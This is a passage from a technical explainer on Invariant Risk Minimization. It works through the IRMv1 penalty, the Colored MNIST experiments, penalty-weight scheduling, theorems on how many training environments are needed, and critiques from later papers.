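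Neither version comes close to the invariant rule. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why by proving that, under standard technical conditions, a solution to the robust problem is also a stationary point of some weighted average of the training errors. For any weighting of these two environments, the best predictor has a coefficient of at least 0.91 on X₂. Robust optimisation therefore protects against mixtures of the training environments, whereas the rule based on X₁ also holds at noise levels outside the training range.

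Domain adaptation methods often look for a representation with the same distribution in every environment. This rules out X₁, because its variance is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. The only linear combination of X₁ and X₂ with the same distribution in both environments is the one that is always zero. Some methods match the distributions only among examples with the same target value, but this also rules out X₁, because its variance given Y is 5 in one environment and 10 in the other.

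Matching can do harm in classification as well. Suppose that half the pictures in one environment show cows and 90% do in another, and that nothing else differs. A classifier that is perfect in the first environment labels half of its pictures "cow". If its features have the same distribution in the second, it labels half of those "cow" too and gets at least 40% of them wrong. Ordinary training on the first environment would have worked in both. (Arjovsky and colleagues, who devised the example, put the classifier's accuracy at 20% at most, but the correct ceiling is 60%.)

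ICP fails on Example 1 because it compares residuals. The residual Y − X₁ is the noise in Y, whose variance differs between the environments, so with enough data ICP rejects X₁. It also rejects X₂, the pair and the empty set, so it accepts no subset. Example 1 violates ICP's assumption that the noise in Y has the same distribution in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues drop this assumption because noise levels vary in real problems without affecting the best prediction from the causes.

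### The definition and the optimisation problem

In Example 1, the best way to predict Y from X₁ stays the same even though the distributions of X₁, Y and the residuals all change. Arjovsky and colleagues base their definition of invariance on this. A representation Φ elicits an invariant predictor w∘Φ (apply Φ, then w) across a set of environments if a single classifier w is optimal in all of them:

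w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, for every environment e

The argmin is the set of classifiers with the lowest risk.

For squared error and cross-entropy there is an equivalent condition that is easier to check. The best prediction for a feature value h is the average of Y among examples with that value. The same classifier is therefore optimal in environments e and e′ if these averages agree:

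E[Yᵉ | Φ(Xᵉ) = h] = E[Yᵉ′ | Φ(Xᵉ′) = h]

This must hold for every h that occurs in both environments. For classification, Lopez-Paz expresses the condition as independence between Y and the environment, given Φ(X).

The two countries from the first section illustrate the condition. Of the pictures with a green background, 80% show cows in one country and 90% in the other, so background colour is not invariant. In both countries, 85% of the pictures in which the blurry shape looks like a cow do show cows, so shape is invariant. Shape and colour together are not invariant, because if the shape and colour rules err independently, a picture with a cow-like shape on green shows a cow 96% of the time in one country and 98% in the other.

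The condition does not restrict feature values that occur in only one environment. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) also stress in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the equivalence holds only if w can be any function. If w must be linear, additional representations can qualify as invariant without satisfying the condition on averages.

An invariant predictor can still be useless. A representation that maps every input to zero is invariant whenever the average target is the same in every environment, because the best constant prediction is then the same too. IRM therefore looks for the invariant predictor with the lowest total loss on the training environments:

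minimise Σ Rᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over e in ℰ_tr
subject to w ∈ argmin Rᵉ(w̄∘Φ) over all w̄, for every e in ℰ_tr

The first line alone is ERM with equal weight on each environment. In Example 1, the empty representation always predicts 0, and its expected squared errors in the two environments sum to 60. Predicting from X₁ reduces this total to 30. Keeping both inputs violates the constraint, as does any linear mixture of them that includes X₂ and is correlated with Y, so IRM selects X₁. Without the constraint, the total error would be below 2, so enforcing invariance greatly increases the training error.

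The problem combines an outer search for Φ and w with separate inner searches, in the constraint, for the best classifier in each environment. Repeating the inner searches for every change to a neural network would take a lot of computation, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the constraint with a gradient penalty in IRMv1, the trainable version.

### The link between invariance and causation

Arjovsky and colleagues consider ℰ_all, the set of environments that valid interventions can produce. They claim that a predictor is invariant across ℰ_all if and only if it has the lowest possible worst-case risk, and if and only if it predicts from the direct causes of Y alone. They give no proof, but Example 1 makes the reasoning clear. Predicting Y by X₁ remains correct on average because valid interventions preserve the average of Y given its direct causes, whereas any linear rule that uses X₂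 fails badly in some environment. Even the empty representation is no longer invariant, because an intervention can set X₁ to 5, which moves the average of Y from 0 to 5.

The claim depends on which interventions count as valid. If no valid intervention could disturb X₂, for example, there might be no reason to discard it.

Arjovsky and colleagues also argue that invariance is useful where causes are hard to identify. The ideal gas law, for example, holds across experiments and relates pressure, volume and temperature without treating any of them as the cause of the others. For images, they expect invariant correlations to be a proxy for causal relations between the objects in front of the camera.

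### Effects can be stable too

A feature can have a stable relation to the target without causing it. Suppose the noise in Y has variance 10 in every environment of Example 1, and only the variance of X₁ differs. The best weights on X₁ and X₂ are then 0.09 and 0.91 in every environment. A predictor that uses both inputs is therefore invariant and far more accurate than one that uses X₁ alone, so IRM would keep X₂ even though it is an effect of Y. This is the right choice as long as nothing disturbs the link from Y to X₂. If X₂ is set to a million in a later environment, the predictions will be wildly wrong, and no one could have foreseen this from the training data.

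*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) proves that if no intervention acts on Y itself, predicting Y from its stable blanket is at least as accurate in every environment as predicting it from its direct causes alone. The stable blanket, which also appears in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression* (2019), contains Y's direct causes, the direct effects of Y that are neither targeted by interventions nor downstream of a targeted effect, and the other direct causes of those included effects.

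They also tested the idea on a light tunnel, a laboratory device with a coloured light source that shines on sensors. The target was a yes-or-no value computed from one infrared sensor, and a simulated opponent could intervene on two other sensors to push the predictions down. A method that selects variables for invariance and accuracy chose the light settings and two sensors that the opponent could not alter. Those two sensors probably share a hidden influence with the target, such as background lighting, rather than causing it. Predictions from these variables had a lower error than predictions from the light settings alone, and no other predictor in the comparison did better under any but the weakest interventions.

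In Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, the label generates even the stable features. They note that the causal direction could equally be reversed, because the same data would arise if the stable features determined the label's probability by a fixed rule. Kamath and colleagues study a smaller case in which the label generates two binary features. The first differs from the label at a fixed rate, and the second at a rate that varies by environment. The only two invariant predictors are a constant and one that uses just the first feature. IRM can therefore find a stable feature that is an effect of the label.

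For real pictures, even the direction of causation is debatable. The 2019 paper ends with a dialogue between two students. One recalls the argument that a writer's intention to draw a 7 causes the pixels. The other replies that annotators look at the pixels and then choose a label, so the pixels cause the label. The answer can also depend on where the label comes from. If the input is an X-ray and the label is a biopsy result, nobody produced the label by looking at the X-ray.

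A further objection is that a feature can be worth using even if its relation to the target varies. Gu and colleagues consider a background that matches the animal in 95% of pictures in one environment and 70% in another. An invariant predictor does not use the background, so it loses useful information in any environment where the two match in more than 50% of pictures.

A non-invariant predictor can outperform an invariant one even in the worst case. Kühne and colleagues construct an example in which the target is a coin flip and one feature agrees with it at least 90% of the time in every environment, though the exact rate varies. The stable blanket is empty, so the predictor based on it always gives a probability of 50% and has an expected squared error of 0.25. A predictor that assigns 90% probability to the value indicated by the feature never has an expected squared error above 0.09.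 This example does not contradict the claim that invariance gives the best worst-case risk, but only because ℰ_all also includes interventions that make the feature independent of the target.

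## The trainable version, IRMv1, and the Colored MNIST test

IRMv1 replaces the repeated searches for each environment's best classifier with one derivative per environment. Arjovsky and colleagues derive it in several steps, most of which fix a problem in an earlier attempt.

### From a constraint to a penalty

The derivation starts by allowing violations of the constraint and charging for them:

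minimise Σ [Rᵉ(w∘Φ) + λ · D(w, Φ, e)] over Φ and w, summing over e in ℰ_tr

D is zero when w is optimal in environment e and positive otherwise. The penalty weight λ controls how heavily the objective penalises violations. Gradient descent can solve this kind of problem if D changes smoothly with Φ and w.

With linear classifiers and squared error, a formula gives the best classifier for each environment. The squared distance between w and that classifier is an obvious choice for D, but it behaves badly even in Example 1, where X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂. Suppose the representation outputs X₁ and c·X₂, so that c controls how much of the spurious variable the representation includes, and the classifier puts weight 1 on the first output and 0 on the second. The invariant solution is c = 0.

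In the environment with σ² = 10, the best weights on X₁ and X₂ are 0.09 and 0.91, so the best classifier on top of this representation has weights 0.09 and 0.91/c. As c shrinks toward zero, the second weight grows without bound, and so does the distance. At exactly c = 0, the second output is always zero, the best weight on X₁ is 1, and the distance drops to zero.

| c | Squared distance to the best classifier | Violation of the normal equations |
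|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.65 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 83.5 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 8,265 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent on the distance would push c away from the solution, because a larger c gives a smaller penalty. Arjovsky and colleagues write that the distance approaches zero as c grows, but in this environment it falls towards 0.83. Strong regularisation of the least-squares fit did not fix the problem.

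The last column of the table shows their replacement. A linear classifier w is the least-squares optimum when it satisfies the normal equations:

E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w = E[Φ(X)Y]

In words, the prediction errors must be uncorrelated with every feature. Solving for w requires inverting the matrix on the left, which amounts to dividing by something close to zero when c is small. Arjovsky and colleagues skip the inversion and measure how far the two sides differ:

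D_lin(w, Φ, e) = ‖E[Φ(X)Φ(X)ᵀ] w − E[Φ(X)Y]‖²

This is still zero exactly when w is optimal. In the example it equals c²σ⁴, which falls smoothly to zero as c does.

### Fixing the classifier

Dividing every output of Φ by 10 and multiplying w by 10 leaves the predictions and the loss unchanged, but it cuts the new penalty, D_lin, by a factor of 100. Training could therefore make the penalty vanish by rescaling Φ and w, without making the predictor any more invariant.

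The loophole exists because w can undo any invertible change to Φ. Arjovsky and colleagues close it by fixing w at some nonzero value and training only Φ. This excludes no invariant predictors, since any of them can be rewritten to use the chosen w.

If any nonzero vector will do, then so will (1, 0, …, 0), which ignores every output of Φ except the first. Φ may as well output a single number, with the scalar 1.0 as the classifier. It seems odd that a single number should be enough to monitor invariance, but for linear predictors there is a theorem. A linear predictor with weight vector v can be split into a representation and a linear classifier that is optimal in every environment if and only if

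vᵀ∇Rᵉ(v) = 0 for every environment e

The left side is the slope of the risk when all the weights in v grow in proportion. A predictor therefore passes if multiplying all its predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 does not lower the error in any environment.

Example 1 shows how much this modest condition can achieve. For a predictor with weight a on X₁ and b on X₂, it becomes

σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b² = 0

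The equation must hold for both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. Subtracting one version from the other shows that the bracket is zero, so b must be zero, and then a is either 0 or 1. With two environments, the only predictors left are the one that always outputs 0 and the invariant one, Ŷ = X₁. The second has the lower loss, so IRM selects it.

The condition is weaker with more inputs, because each environment supplies only one equation regardless of the number of weights. A predictor that always outputs zero satisfies all of these equations. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that the solutions can form several disconnected pieces, so the result of training can depend on the initial weights.

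### The formula and the algorithm

For a scalar classifier and squared error (with a factor of ½ in front of the loss), D_lin is just the square of the risk's slope in w. That slope also exists for cross-entropy and other smooth convex losses, which gives the final form of IRMv1:

minimise Σ [Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · ‖∇_{w|w=1.0} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖²] over Φ, summing over e in ℰ_tr

The symbol ∇_{w|w=1.0} means the derivative with respect to w, evaluated at w = 1. Φ is now the whole predictor, and w is a dummy scalar that training never changes. If Φ has several outputs, w multiplies all of them.

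In yes-or-no classification with cross-entropy, Φ(x) is the logit, and the derivative is the average of (p − y)·Φ(x), where p is the predicted probability that the label y is 1. A positive derivative means the model is overconfident in that environment, and a negative one means it is underconfident. IRMv1 penalises both errors. A model that relies on the background tends to be underconfident where the background predicts the label well and overconfident where it predicts the label poorly.

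Arjovsky and colleagues argue that a linear classifier is not too restrictive for a neural network, because a flexible enough Φ can absorb any nonlinear step the classifier would have performed. But the restriction does weaken the test for invariance. A predictor that always outputs zero has no penalty, even when the average target is not zero and the predictor is therefore not invariant. Arjovsky and colleagues expected the loss term to rule out such predictors, but left open whether other non-invariant predictors could do well on both the loss and the penalty.

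In practice a program estimates each slope from a batch of examples, and the square of that estimate exceeds the true squared slope, on average, by the variance of the estimate. Suppose the true slope is zero, the slopes of individual examples have a standard deviation of 1, and the batch has 100 examples. The squared estimate then averages 0.01, and with λ = 100,000 this adds an average of 1,000 to the loss of a predictor whose penalty should be zero. Arjovsky and colleagues instead draw two separate batches from the same environment and multiply their estimated slopes. Because the errors of the two estimates are independent, the product equals the true squared slope on average, although a single product can be negative.

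```
repeat:
    total = 0
    for each training environment e:
        draw two separate batches, A and B, from e
        gA = slope of the average loss on A as w varies, at w = 1
        gB = slope of the average loss on B as w varies, at w = 1
        total = total + average loss on A and B + λ · gA · gB
    adjust Φ by one gradient step to lower total
```

The gradient step differentiates through gA and gB, so it needs second derivatives, which standard software can compute. Arjovsky and colleagues provide a program of about thirty lines for Example 1. The program multiplies the loss by 0.00001 instead of multiplying the penalty by 100,000, as in the formula. This keeps the gradients small without changing the solution.

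"Invariant Risk Minimization" first tested IRMv1 on larger versions of Example 1, with ten dimensions for each input variable and data from three environments. Some versions added a hidden variable that influenced everything else, and some mixed the inputs so that no single column was purely stable or purely spurious. Across all eight versions, IRMv1 estimated the weights on the causes and effects of Y more accurately than ERM or invariant causal prediction, and in most cases its errors were orders of magnitude smaller than those of ERM. These problems are linear and follow the theory closely, so they provide little evidence about neural networks, which the paper tested on Colored MNIST.

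### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues built this task from the MNIST handwritten digits in three steps:

1. Give each image a preliminary label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with probability 25% to get the final label.
3. Colour the digit red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, but swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment.

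The swap probability is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. Colour therefore matches the label 80% and 90% of the time in training, and 10% of the time in the test. Shape matches the label 75% of the time in all three environments. The network is small, with two hidden layers, and takes the images at 14 by 14 pixels.

| Model | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
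|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant model | 75% | 75% |

Label noise limits an invariant model's accuracy to 75%. Even if a model recognises every digit correctly, its prediction is wrong whenever the random flip has changed the label, and the digit's shape gives no information about the flip. Colour does, because step 3 derives it from the final label, but an invariant model cannot use colour.

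Predicting the label from colour alone is right on 85% of the pooled training images. No rule does better on new images from the same mixture, so ERM's training accuracy of 87.4% means the network also fitted some of the label noise. Using colour alone would score 10% on the test, and ERM scored higher, so the network must sometimes have predicted against the colour.

IRMv1's test accuracy was about six points below that of the greyscale model, which receives no colour information. Its accuracy fell by almost four points between training and test, while the greyscale model's barely changed, so IRMv1 probably still used colour a little. Its test accuracy also had a wider spread, ±2.5 points against ±0.6 for ERM. Arjovsky and colleagues checked invariance directly by plotting how often the label was 1 for each value of the network's output. The curves for the three environments lay much closer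 together for IRMv1 than for ERM, except at extreme outputs, where the researchers suspect there were too few examples to estimate small differences.

### The same problem with two bits

The model with two binary features from Kamath and colleagues is a version of the task simple enough to solve by hand. The label Y, the shape and the colour are each +1 or −1. Shape equals Y 75% of the time, and colour equals Y 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. The loss is half the squared error, ½(f − Y)², so the slope at w = 1 is the average of (f − Y)·f.

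Take a predictor that outputs c × colour. Its square is always c², and the average of colour × Y is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 in the first environment and 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 in the second. The two slopes are therefore

c² − 0.8c and c² − 0.6c

The first is zero at c = 0.8 and the second at c = 0.6, so no nonzero value of c makes both zero. The total loss is lowest at c = 0.7. The average of shape × Y is 0.5 in both environments, so the slope for 0.5 × shape is zero in both.

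| Predictor | Slope where colour is 90% right | Slope where colour is 80% right | Summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 × colour | −0.07 | +0.07 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 × shape | 0 | 0 | 0.75 |

With λ = 0, colour has the lower total. The penalty adds λ · (0.07² + 0.07²) = 0.0098λ to the total for colour and nothing to the total for shape, so shape has the lower total once λ exceeds 0.24/0.0098, or about 24.5.

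ERM does better than either of these by using both bits. Its predictor is about 0.29 × shape + 0.60 × colour, with a summed loss of 0.44 and slopes of −0.042 and +0.042. Shape has a lower IRMv1 total than this predictor only when λ is above about 87. Even then, using a little colour is slightly better than using shape alone, because it reduces the loss while adding almost nothing to the penalty. At λ = 1,000 the best combination is roughly 0.54 × shape + 0.10 × colour, and at λ = 100,000 the weight on colour falls to about 0.001, which is one reason to make λ very large.

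When the correlation between colour and Y reverses at test time, so that they agree only 10% of the time, the ERM predictor is wrong 90% of the time and its loss rises to 0.985. Always predicting 0 would give a loss of 0.5. The shape predictor's loss stays at 0.375, the same as in training.

The full IRM problem and the version with a scalar classifier have the same solution here, but this depends on the amount of label noise. At 25% noise, the only symmetric predictors with no penalty in either environment are 0 and 0.5 × shape. Below about 14.6%, some predictors that use colour would also have no penalty.

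### Setting and scheduling the penalty weight

The two-bit model also explains why a large λ from the start tends to fail. A new network's outputs are near zero, where the penalty is also near zero. Gradually increasing the weight to move from 0 to 0.5 × shape lowers the loss by 0.125 in each environment. But halfway there, at 0.25 × shape, the slope is −0.0625, which gives a penalty of about 390 per environment when λ = 100,000. This penalty far exceeds the reduction in loss, so gradient descent will not cross the barrier.

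Starting from the ERM predictor avoids the barrier, because the penalty falls throughout as weight shifts gradually from colour to shape. The slopes are about ±0.025 at 0.44 × shape + 0.44 × colour and about ±0.005 at 0.54 × shape + 0.10 × colour.

The original experiments used such a schedule. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes a related method, reports that the penalty weight λ jumped to about 91,257 after 190 of 501 steps, and that these settings came from a random search over 50 trials. Before the jump, λ was 1, so the early steps were close to ordinary training. Each step used all 25,000 images from each environment, so the slope estimates had little noise.

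A programmer who reproduced the test for *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, a public code repository, ran into both kinds of failure. When the penalty was too large, the network gave the same output for every image and never recovered from 50% accuracy. With too small a penalty, it behaved like ERM, with a test accuracy of about 10%. Raising λ gradually from zero helped most, though training remained unstable across random seeds.

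In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022), two of whom co-wrote the IRM paper, tested how initialization affects nine methods for OOD accuracy on Colored MNIST. All nine failed from a random initialization, even with the penalty weight and stopping point chosen for the best test accuracy. IRMv1 reached 54.0% from a random initialization and 68.9% when ordinary training came first. For some methods, too much of this initial training lowered accuracy by more than 20 points.

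Their other experiment is more troubling for the method. They started networks at the correct solution, obtained by training on images without the colour cue, and then applied six of the methods, including IRMv1, with the largest penalty weight in their search. Test accuracy declined during training as the networks went back to relying on colour. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such penalties are too strong to optimise reliably and too weak to enforce the constraint. In the two-bit model, a large λ leaves colour almost no weight at the optimum, so this decline must come from something the model omits, such as the network's ability to fit individual training images.

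There is no agreed schedule. *When is invariance useful in an Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem?* (2020) reports that the original program worked on Colored MNIST only when the jump came after roughly 200 to 300 steps. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, made it work consistently, even with no jump. *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) reports better results for IRMv1 after clearing the optimiser's memory of past gradients at the end of the first phase. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) uses plain ERM for the first 400 of 600 training steps, then tries penalty weights from only 50 to 5,000. The thesis suggests that this kind of first phase can probably replace the more delicate schedules.

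Choosing λ itself is harder, because a smaller value always gives a lower training loss. Kamath and colleagues knew of no principled way to do it. Arjovsky and colleagues drew settings at random and kept the network with the highest worst-case accuracy across the training and test environments, so the choice relied on test data that a developer would not normally have. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) keeps the 190-step schedule but uses held-out data from the training environments to pick λ from values between 10,000 and 100,000.

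Choosing settings by test performance inflates the 66.9%, but it does not explain all of IRMv1's advantage over ERM. Kamath and colleagues trained networks 100 times with squared loss and settings drawn at random from the original ranges. IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM overall, although the network with the best training objective did worse on the test than always answering 0.

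### What the design of the test contributed

IRMv1 learned to rely mainly on a feature that was less predictive than colour in both sets of training images, because colour's reliability differed between the sets. This demonstrates the principle, but Arjovsky and colleagues designed the task so that ERM would fail and the penalty could work.

The label noise is the most important design choice in Colored MNIST. It makes the task hard for ERM because colour becomes a better predictor of the label than the digit in both training environments. Without the noise, a network could reach zero loss by reading the digits. The noise also makes the task suitable for IRMv1, because it rules out the unwanted zero-penalty predictors in the two-bit model.

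The environments also suit IRMv1 because colour's reliability changes by ten percentage points between them, while shape's stays the same. If colour had been 85% reliable in both, 0.7 × colour would have had a slope of zero in each, and no value of λ would have removed it.

The reversal of the colour correlation at test time also makes ERM's failure look as bad as possible. Shape beats colour in any environment where colour predicts the label correctly less than 75% of the time, so a milder change would also have favoured IRMv1, but by a smaller margin. But if colour had stayed 85% reliable, a colour rule would have beaten even a perfect invariant model by ten percentage points.

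A good score on Colored MNIST is also weak evidence for the invariance principle, because methods based on other ideas can do well on it. Arjovsky and colleagues note that matching the distribution of features among examples with the same label could solve the task equally well, since the mix of digits and labels is the same in every environment. Zhang and colleagues discuss methods that look for the second-easiest feature to learn, which here is shape. Those methods failed on a modified version in which shape was more predictive than colour.

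## What the training environments must supply

Two environments were enough on Colored MNIST because colour was the only shortcut and its reliability differed between them. Photographs and texts contain many shortcuts. A mixture of several can have the same relation to the target across a few environments even if none of them does on its own, and IRM then does not rule it out. For linear models, there are theorems on how many environments are needed to rule out every such mixture. The results for nonlinear models are much less encouraging.

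### The general-position theorem

Arjovsky and colleagues prove a guarantee for linear regression. The input X has d dimensions and is a linear mixture of two sets of hidden variables, Z₁ and Z₂. The target is a weighted sum of the Z₁ variables plus noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of Z₁, but it may be correlated with Z₂, which makes Z₂ spurious. Some linear map must recover Z₁ from X.

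Suppose that a linear representation Φ of rank r (one that keeps r independent combinations of the inputs) elicits an invariant predictor in the training environments. According to the theorem, this predictor is invariant in all environments if the training environments are in linear general position. That takes more than

d − r + d/r

environments, and they must also differ enough in how the inputs vary and correlate.

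To prove this, let qₑ be the average, in environment e, of the prediction error times each input, for any weights v on the inputs. If the classifier on top of Φ is optimal, the errors are uncorrelated with everything Φ keeps, so qₑ lies in the d − r dimensions that Φ discards. General position means that for any wrong v, the vectors qₑ from all the environments span more than d − r dimensions. They would not all fit in the discarded space, so v must be right.

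With d = 10 and r = 5, the formula gives 10 − 5 + 2 = 7, so the theorem needs 8 environments. The number depends heavily on the rank:

| Rank r, with d = 10 | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

A higher rank needs fewer environments because the predictor has to satisfy r equations in each one.

The requirement that environments differ is mild. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that environments with randomly drawn covariances almost never violate it, though two random halves of one dataset do. The number of environments needed is a bigger obstacle. For images, d is the number of pixels, so the theorem could require thousands of environments. Rosenfeld and colleagues add that the theorem doesn't tie the rank of Φ to the IRM objective, so a developer can't tell in advance which row of the table applies. Arjovsky and colleagues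 call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### A threshold for classification

Rosenfeld and colleagues get a sharper result from a specific model of the data:

y = +1 with probability η, otherwise −1
z_c ← y·μ_c + Gaussian noise with variance σ_c²
z_e ← y·μ_e + Gaussian noise with variance σ_e²
x = f(z_c, z_e)

The stable features z_c have the same mean and variance in every environment, while μ_e and σ_e² depend on the environment. The function f produces the picture or text from the features, and never maps two different sets of features to the same input. Let d_e be the number of spurious dimensions and E the number of training environments. The analysis assumes unlimited data, so any failure comes from the objective itself.

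When f is linear, IRM's success depends on whether E exceeds d_e. If it does, and the environments are not specially arranged, every useful linear predictor that satisfies IRM's constraint does not use the spurious features. If E is at most d_e, some predictor that uses spurious features also satisfies the constraint and has lower loss than the best stable predictor, so IRM ranks it higher.

The failure can occur with two spurious features, such as the greenness of the ground and the brightness of the sky, each with variance 1. Suppose they average 2 and 1 for cows in one country, and 1 and 2 in another. For camels the averages are the same with minus signs, and the two animals are equally common. Neither feature has the same relation to the label in both countries, but their sum does, because it averages 3 for cows and −3 for camels in both, with the same variance. The same classifier on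 the sum is therefore optimal in both countries.

A stable feature with variance 1 that averages 1 for cows and −1 for camels gives 84% accuracy on its own. The sum of the spurious features gives 98%, and all three features together give 99%. IRM uses all three because that is the most accurate option, but the resulting predictor is right only 7% of the time in a country where both spurious features reverse. Data from a third country, where greenness and brightness both average 2, would prevent this, because the sum averages 4 there and no other mixture of the two meets the invariance condition in all three countries.

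The general proof looks for a direction p in the space of spurious features along which one classifier is optimal everywhere. The best weight on the feature p·z_e is proportional to p·μ_e/σ_e², so p must satisfy

p·μ_e = σ_e²·m in every environment

for some common number m. These are E equations in d_e + 1 unknowns, namely the entries of p and the number m. With E ≤ d_e there is always a solution other than zero. With more environments there generally isn't, and a slightly longer argument rules out mixtures of stable and spurious features too.

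With 10 spurious dimensions and 3 environments, there are 3 equations in 11 unknowns. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a representation that satisfies the constraint while keeping 10 + 1 − 3 = 8 independent spurious directions. This figure somewhat overstates the problem, because seven of the eight directions are perpendicular to the means of all three environments. Those seven carry no information about the label in training, so the classifier gives them zero weight. All the harm comes from the remaining direction, and ruling it out would take 11 environments.

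This threshold is easier to meet than general position because it depends on the number of independent spurious dimensions rather than the total number of input dimensions. With ten input dimensions, five of them spurious, it requires 6 environments instead of 8. But Rosenfeld and colleagues expect complex data to have far more spurious dimensions than there are environments available.

One simulation used three stable and six spurious dimensions. The stable features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious ones 99.8%. With fewer than six environments, IRM behaved like ERM and failed when the spurious correlations reversed. A few runs succeeded with exactly six, and with more than six IRM came close to the best stable predictor. Even in this simulation, training often collapsed to the ERM solution unless the penalty weight and learning rate were carefully tuned.

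### Nonlinear models

Arjovsky and colleagues looked for a nonlinear version of general position but did not find one. Rosenfeld and colleagues then gave a construction that provides a reason for pessimism.

One can construct a model by drawing a ball, in the space of spurious features, around the average for each class in each training environment, with the balls large enough to contain nearly all the training examples. The representation outputs only the stable features inside the balls. Outside them it outputs all the features, and the classifier on top uses the same weights as ERM. The resulting model is the ideal invariant predictor on almost all the training data and the ERM predictor everywhere else.

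In high dimensions such balls can be tight. With 100 spurious dimensions of variance 1, an example typically lies about 10 units from its class average, and a ball of radius 14.1 misses at most four examples in a million. The penalty shrinks with the square of the fraction missed, so it is practically indistinguishable from zero in any realistic dataset. In a new environment whose averages lie well outside the balls, the model makes ERM's predictions on nearly every example. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough there, its error rate is about 97.5% or higher.

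Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that IRM does not fundamentally improve on ERM for nonlinear data, since ERM already works when the test environments resemble the training ones. This conclusion goes further than their theorem, which proves that a bad model with a near-perfect score exists but not that training finds it. To become that model, a network would have to learn a boundary around each training environment and change its rule outside it, though almost no training examples reward the change. A flexible enough model can also behave arbitrarily where it has no data, whatever the training objective, so the problem isn't specific to IRM.

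The construction also depends on test inputs that fall where training inputs almost never did. Colored MNIST has no such inputs, because every combination of digit and colour occurs in training, yet ERM still fails on it. IRM can therefore help when familiar inputs appear in unfamiliar proportions. Far from the training data, however, the theorem rules out any guarantee from the invariance constraint alone. A guarantee there would also require assumptions about which functions networks tend to learn.

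### When IRM can beat ordinary training

*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* gives a more favourable analysis of IRM that also covers limited data. It considers two situations. In the first, called covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes between environments but the average of Y given the whole input does not. IRM and empirical risk minimisation then approach the same predictor and need about the same number of examples, so IRM has no advantage.

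When a spurious feature is an effect of the target or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM remains biased even with unlimited data, whereas IRM can get as close as desired to the right predictor. The bound on the number of examples needed to get within √ε of that predictor is proportional to 1/ε², so halving the distance can take sixteen times the data. A later correction fixed an error in the proof for linear models and left the main findings unchanged.

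The guarantee still depends on having enough diverse environments. If the target is a polynomial of degree p in the hidden causes and the data have n dimensions, the number of environments must grow like nᵖ. With ten dimensions and degree three, that is on the order of a thousand environments.

The same study tested four versions of Colored MNIST that differ in how colour becomes linked to the label. IRM made fewer errors than ERM when the label influenced the colour, as in the original, and also when the noise that flips the labels influenced the colour. In the second case, though, IRM did only slightly better than guessing, with an error of 45% against 50%, while ERM's error was 70%. A hybrid of these two versions gave a similar ranking. Neither method was clearly better in the last version, where the labels had no noise and colour predicted them only because the researchers mostly kept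 images in which the two matched.

### When the stable feature leaves no doubt

In *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues (2021) explain the tie on the last version. They call stable features fully informative if, once those features are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In that case, a model that also uses a shortcut can still be right in every environment, which makes it invariant.

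Suppose that shape is 1 for a cow and 0 for a camel, and that background is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The rule "cow if shape + 0.9 × background exceeds 0.95" classifies every picture correctly on either background, so even infinitely many environments of this kind wouldn't reveal that it uses the background. But if the grass in a new country is so green that background is 3, the rule labels every camel on that grass a cow.

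This matters a lot if Ahuja and colleagues are right that most datasets with human labels are fully informative. An annotator who can see the animal doesn't need the background to label it. Colored MNIST, on which IRM did well, would then be unusual because its labels are noisy.

For linear classification with fully informative features, Ahuja and colleagues prove that success depends on which feature values occur in training:

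- If the stable features separate the classes cleanly in training but can take values outside the training range later, no algorithm can guarantee success. Several boundaries fit the training data equally well, and they disagree on the new values.
- If every combination of stable and spurious values that occurs later also occurred in training, ERM and IRM both succeed.
- If only the spurious features leave their training range, ERM and IRM both fail, but a better method can succeed.

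Their better method adds an information bottleneck. Among the accurate invariant predictors, it selects the one whose representation has the lowest entropy, or takes the fewest bits to describe. If the background matches the shape in 90% of pictures and the two animals are equally common, a representation with both features has an entropy of 1.47 bits and one with shape alone has 1 bit, so the bottleneck drops the background.

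A preference for compact rules can't replace the invariance constraint. Suppose the stable rule needs two features and the label is noisy, while a single spurious feature predicts the label better in training. The rule that uses the spurious feature is then both more compact and more accurate, so only the invariance constraint rules it out.

In practice, Ahuja and colleagues implement the bottleneck by adding the variance of the model's outputs to the IRMv1 loss, which resembles the penalty on large outputs in spectral decoupling. On a test problem with fully informative features and three environments, ERM got 42% of examples wrong and IRM 45%. Adding the bottleneck reduced both error rates to almost zero. With six environments and the bottleneck, ERM had an error of 2%, but IRM had an error of 43%. More environments shouldn't hurt in theory, so I would put this down to optimisation or tuning.

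### Shortcuts that never vary

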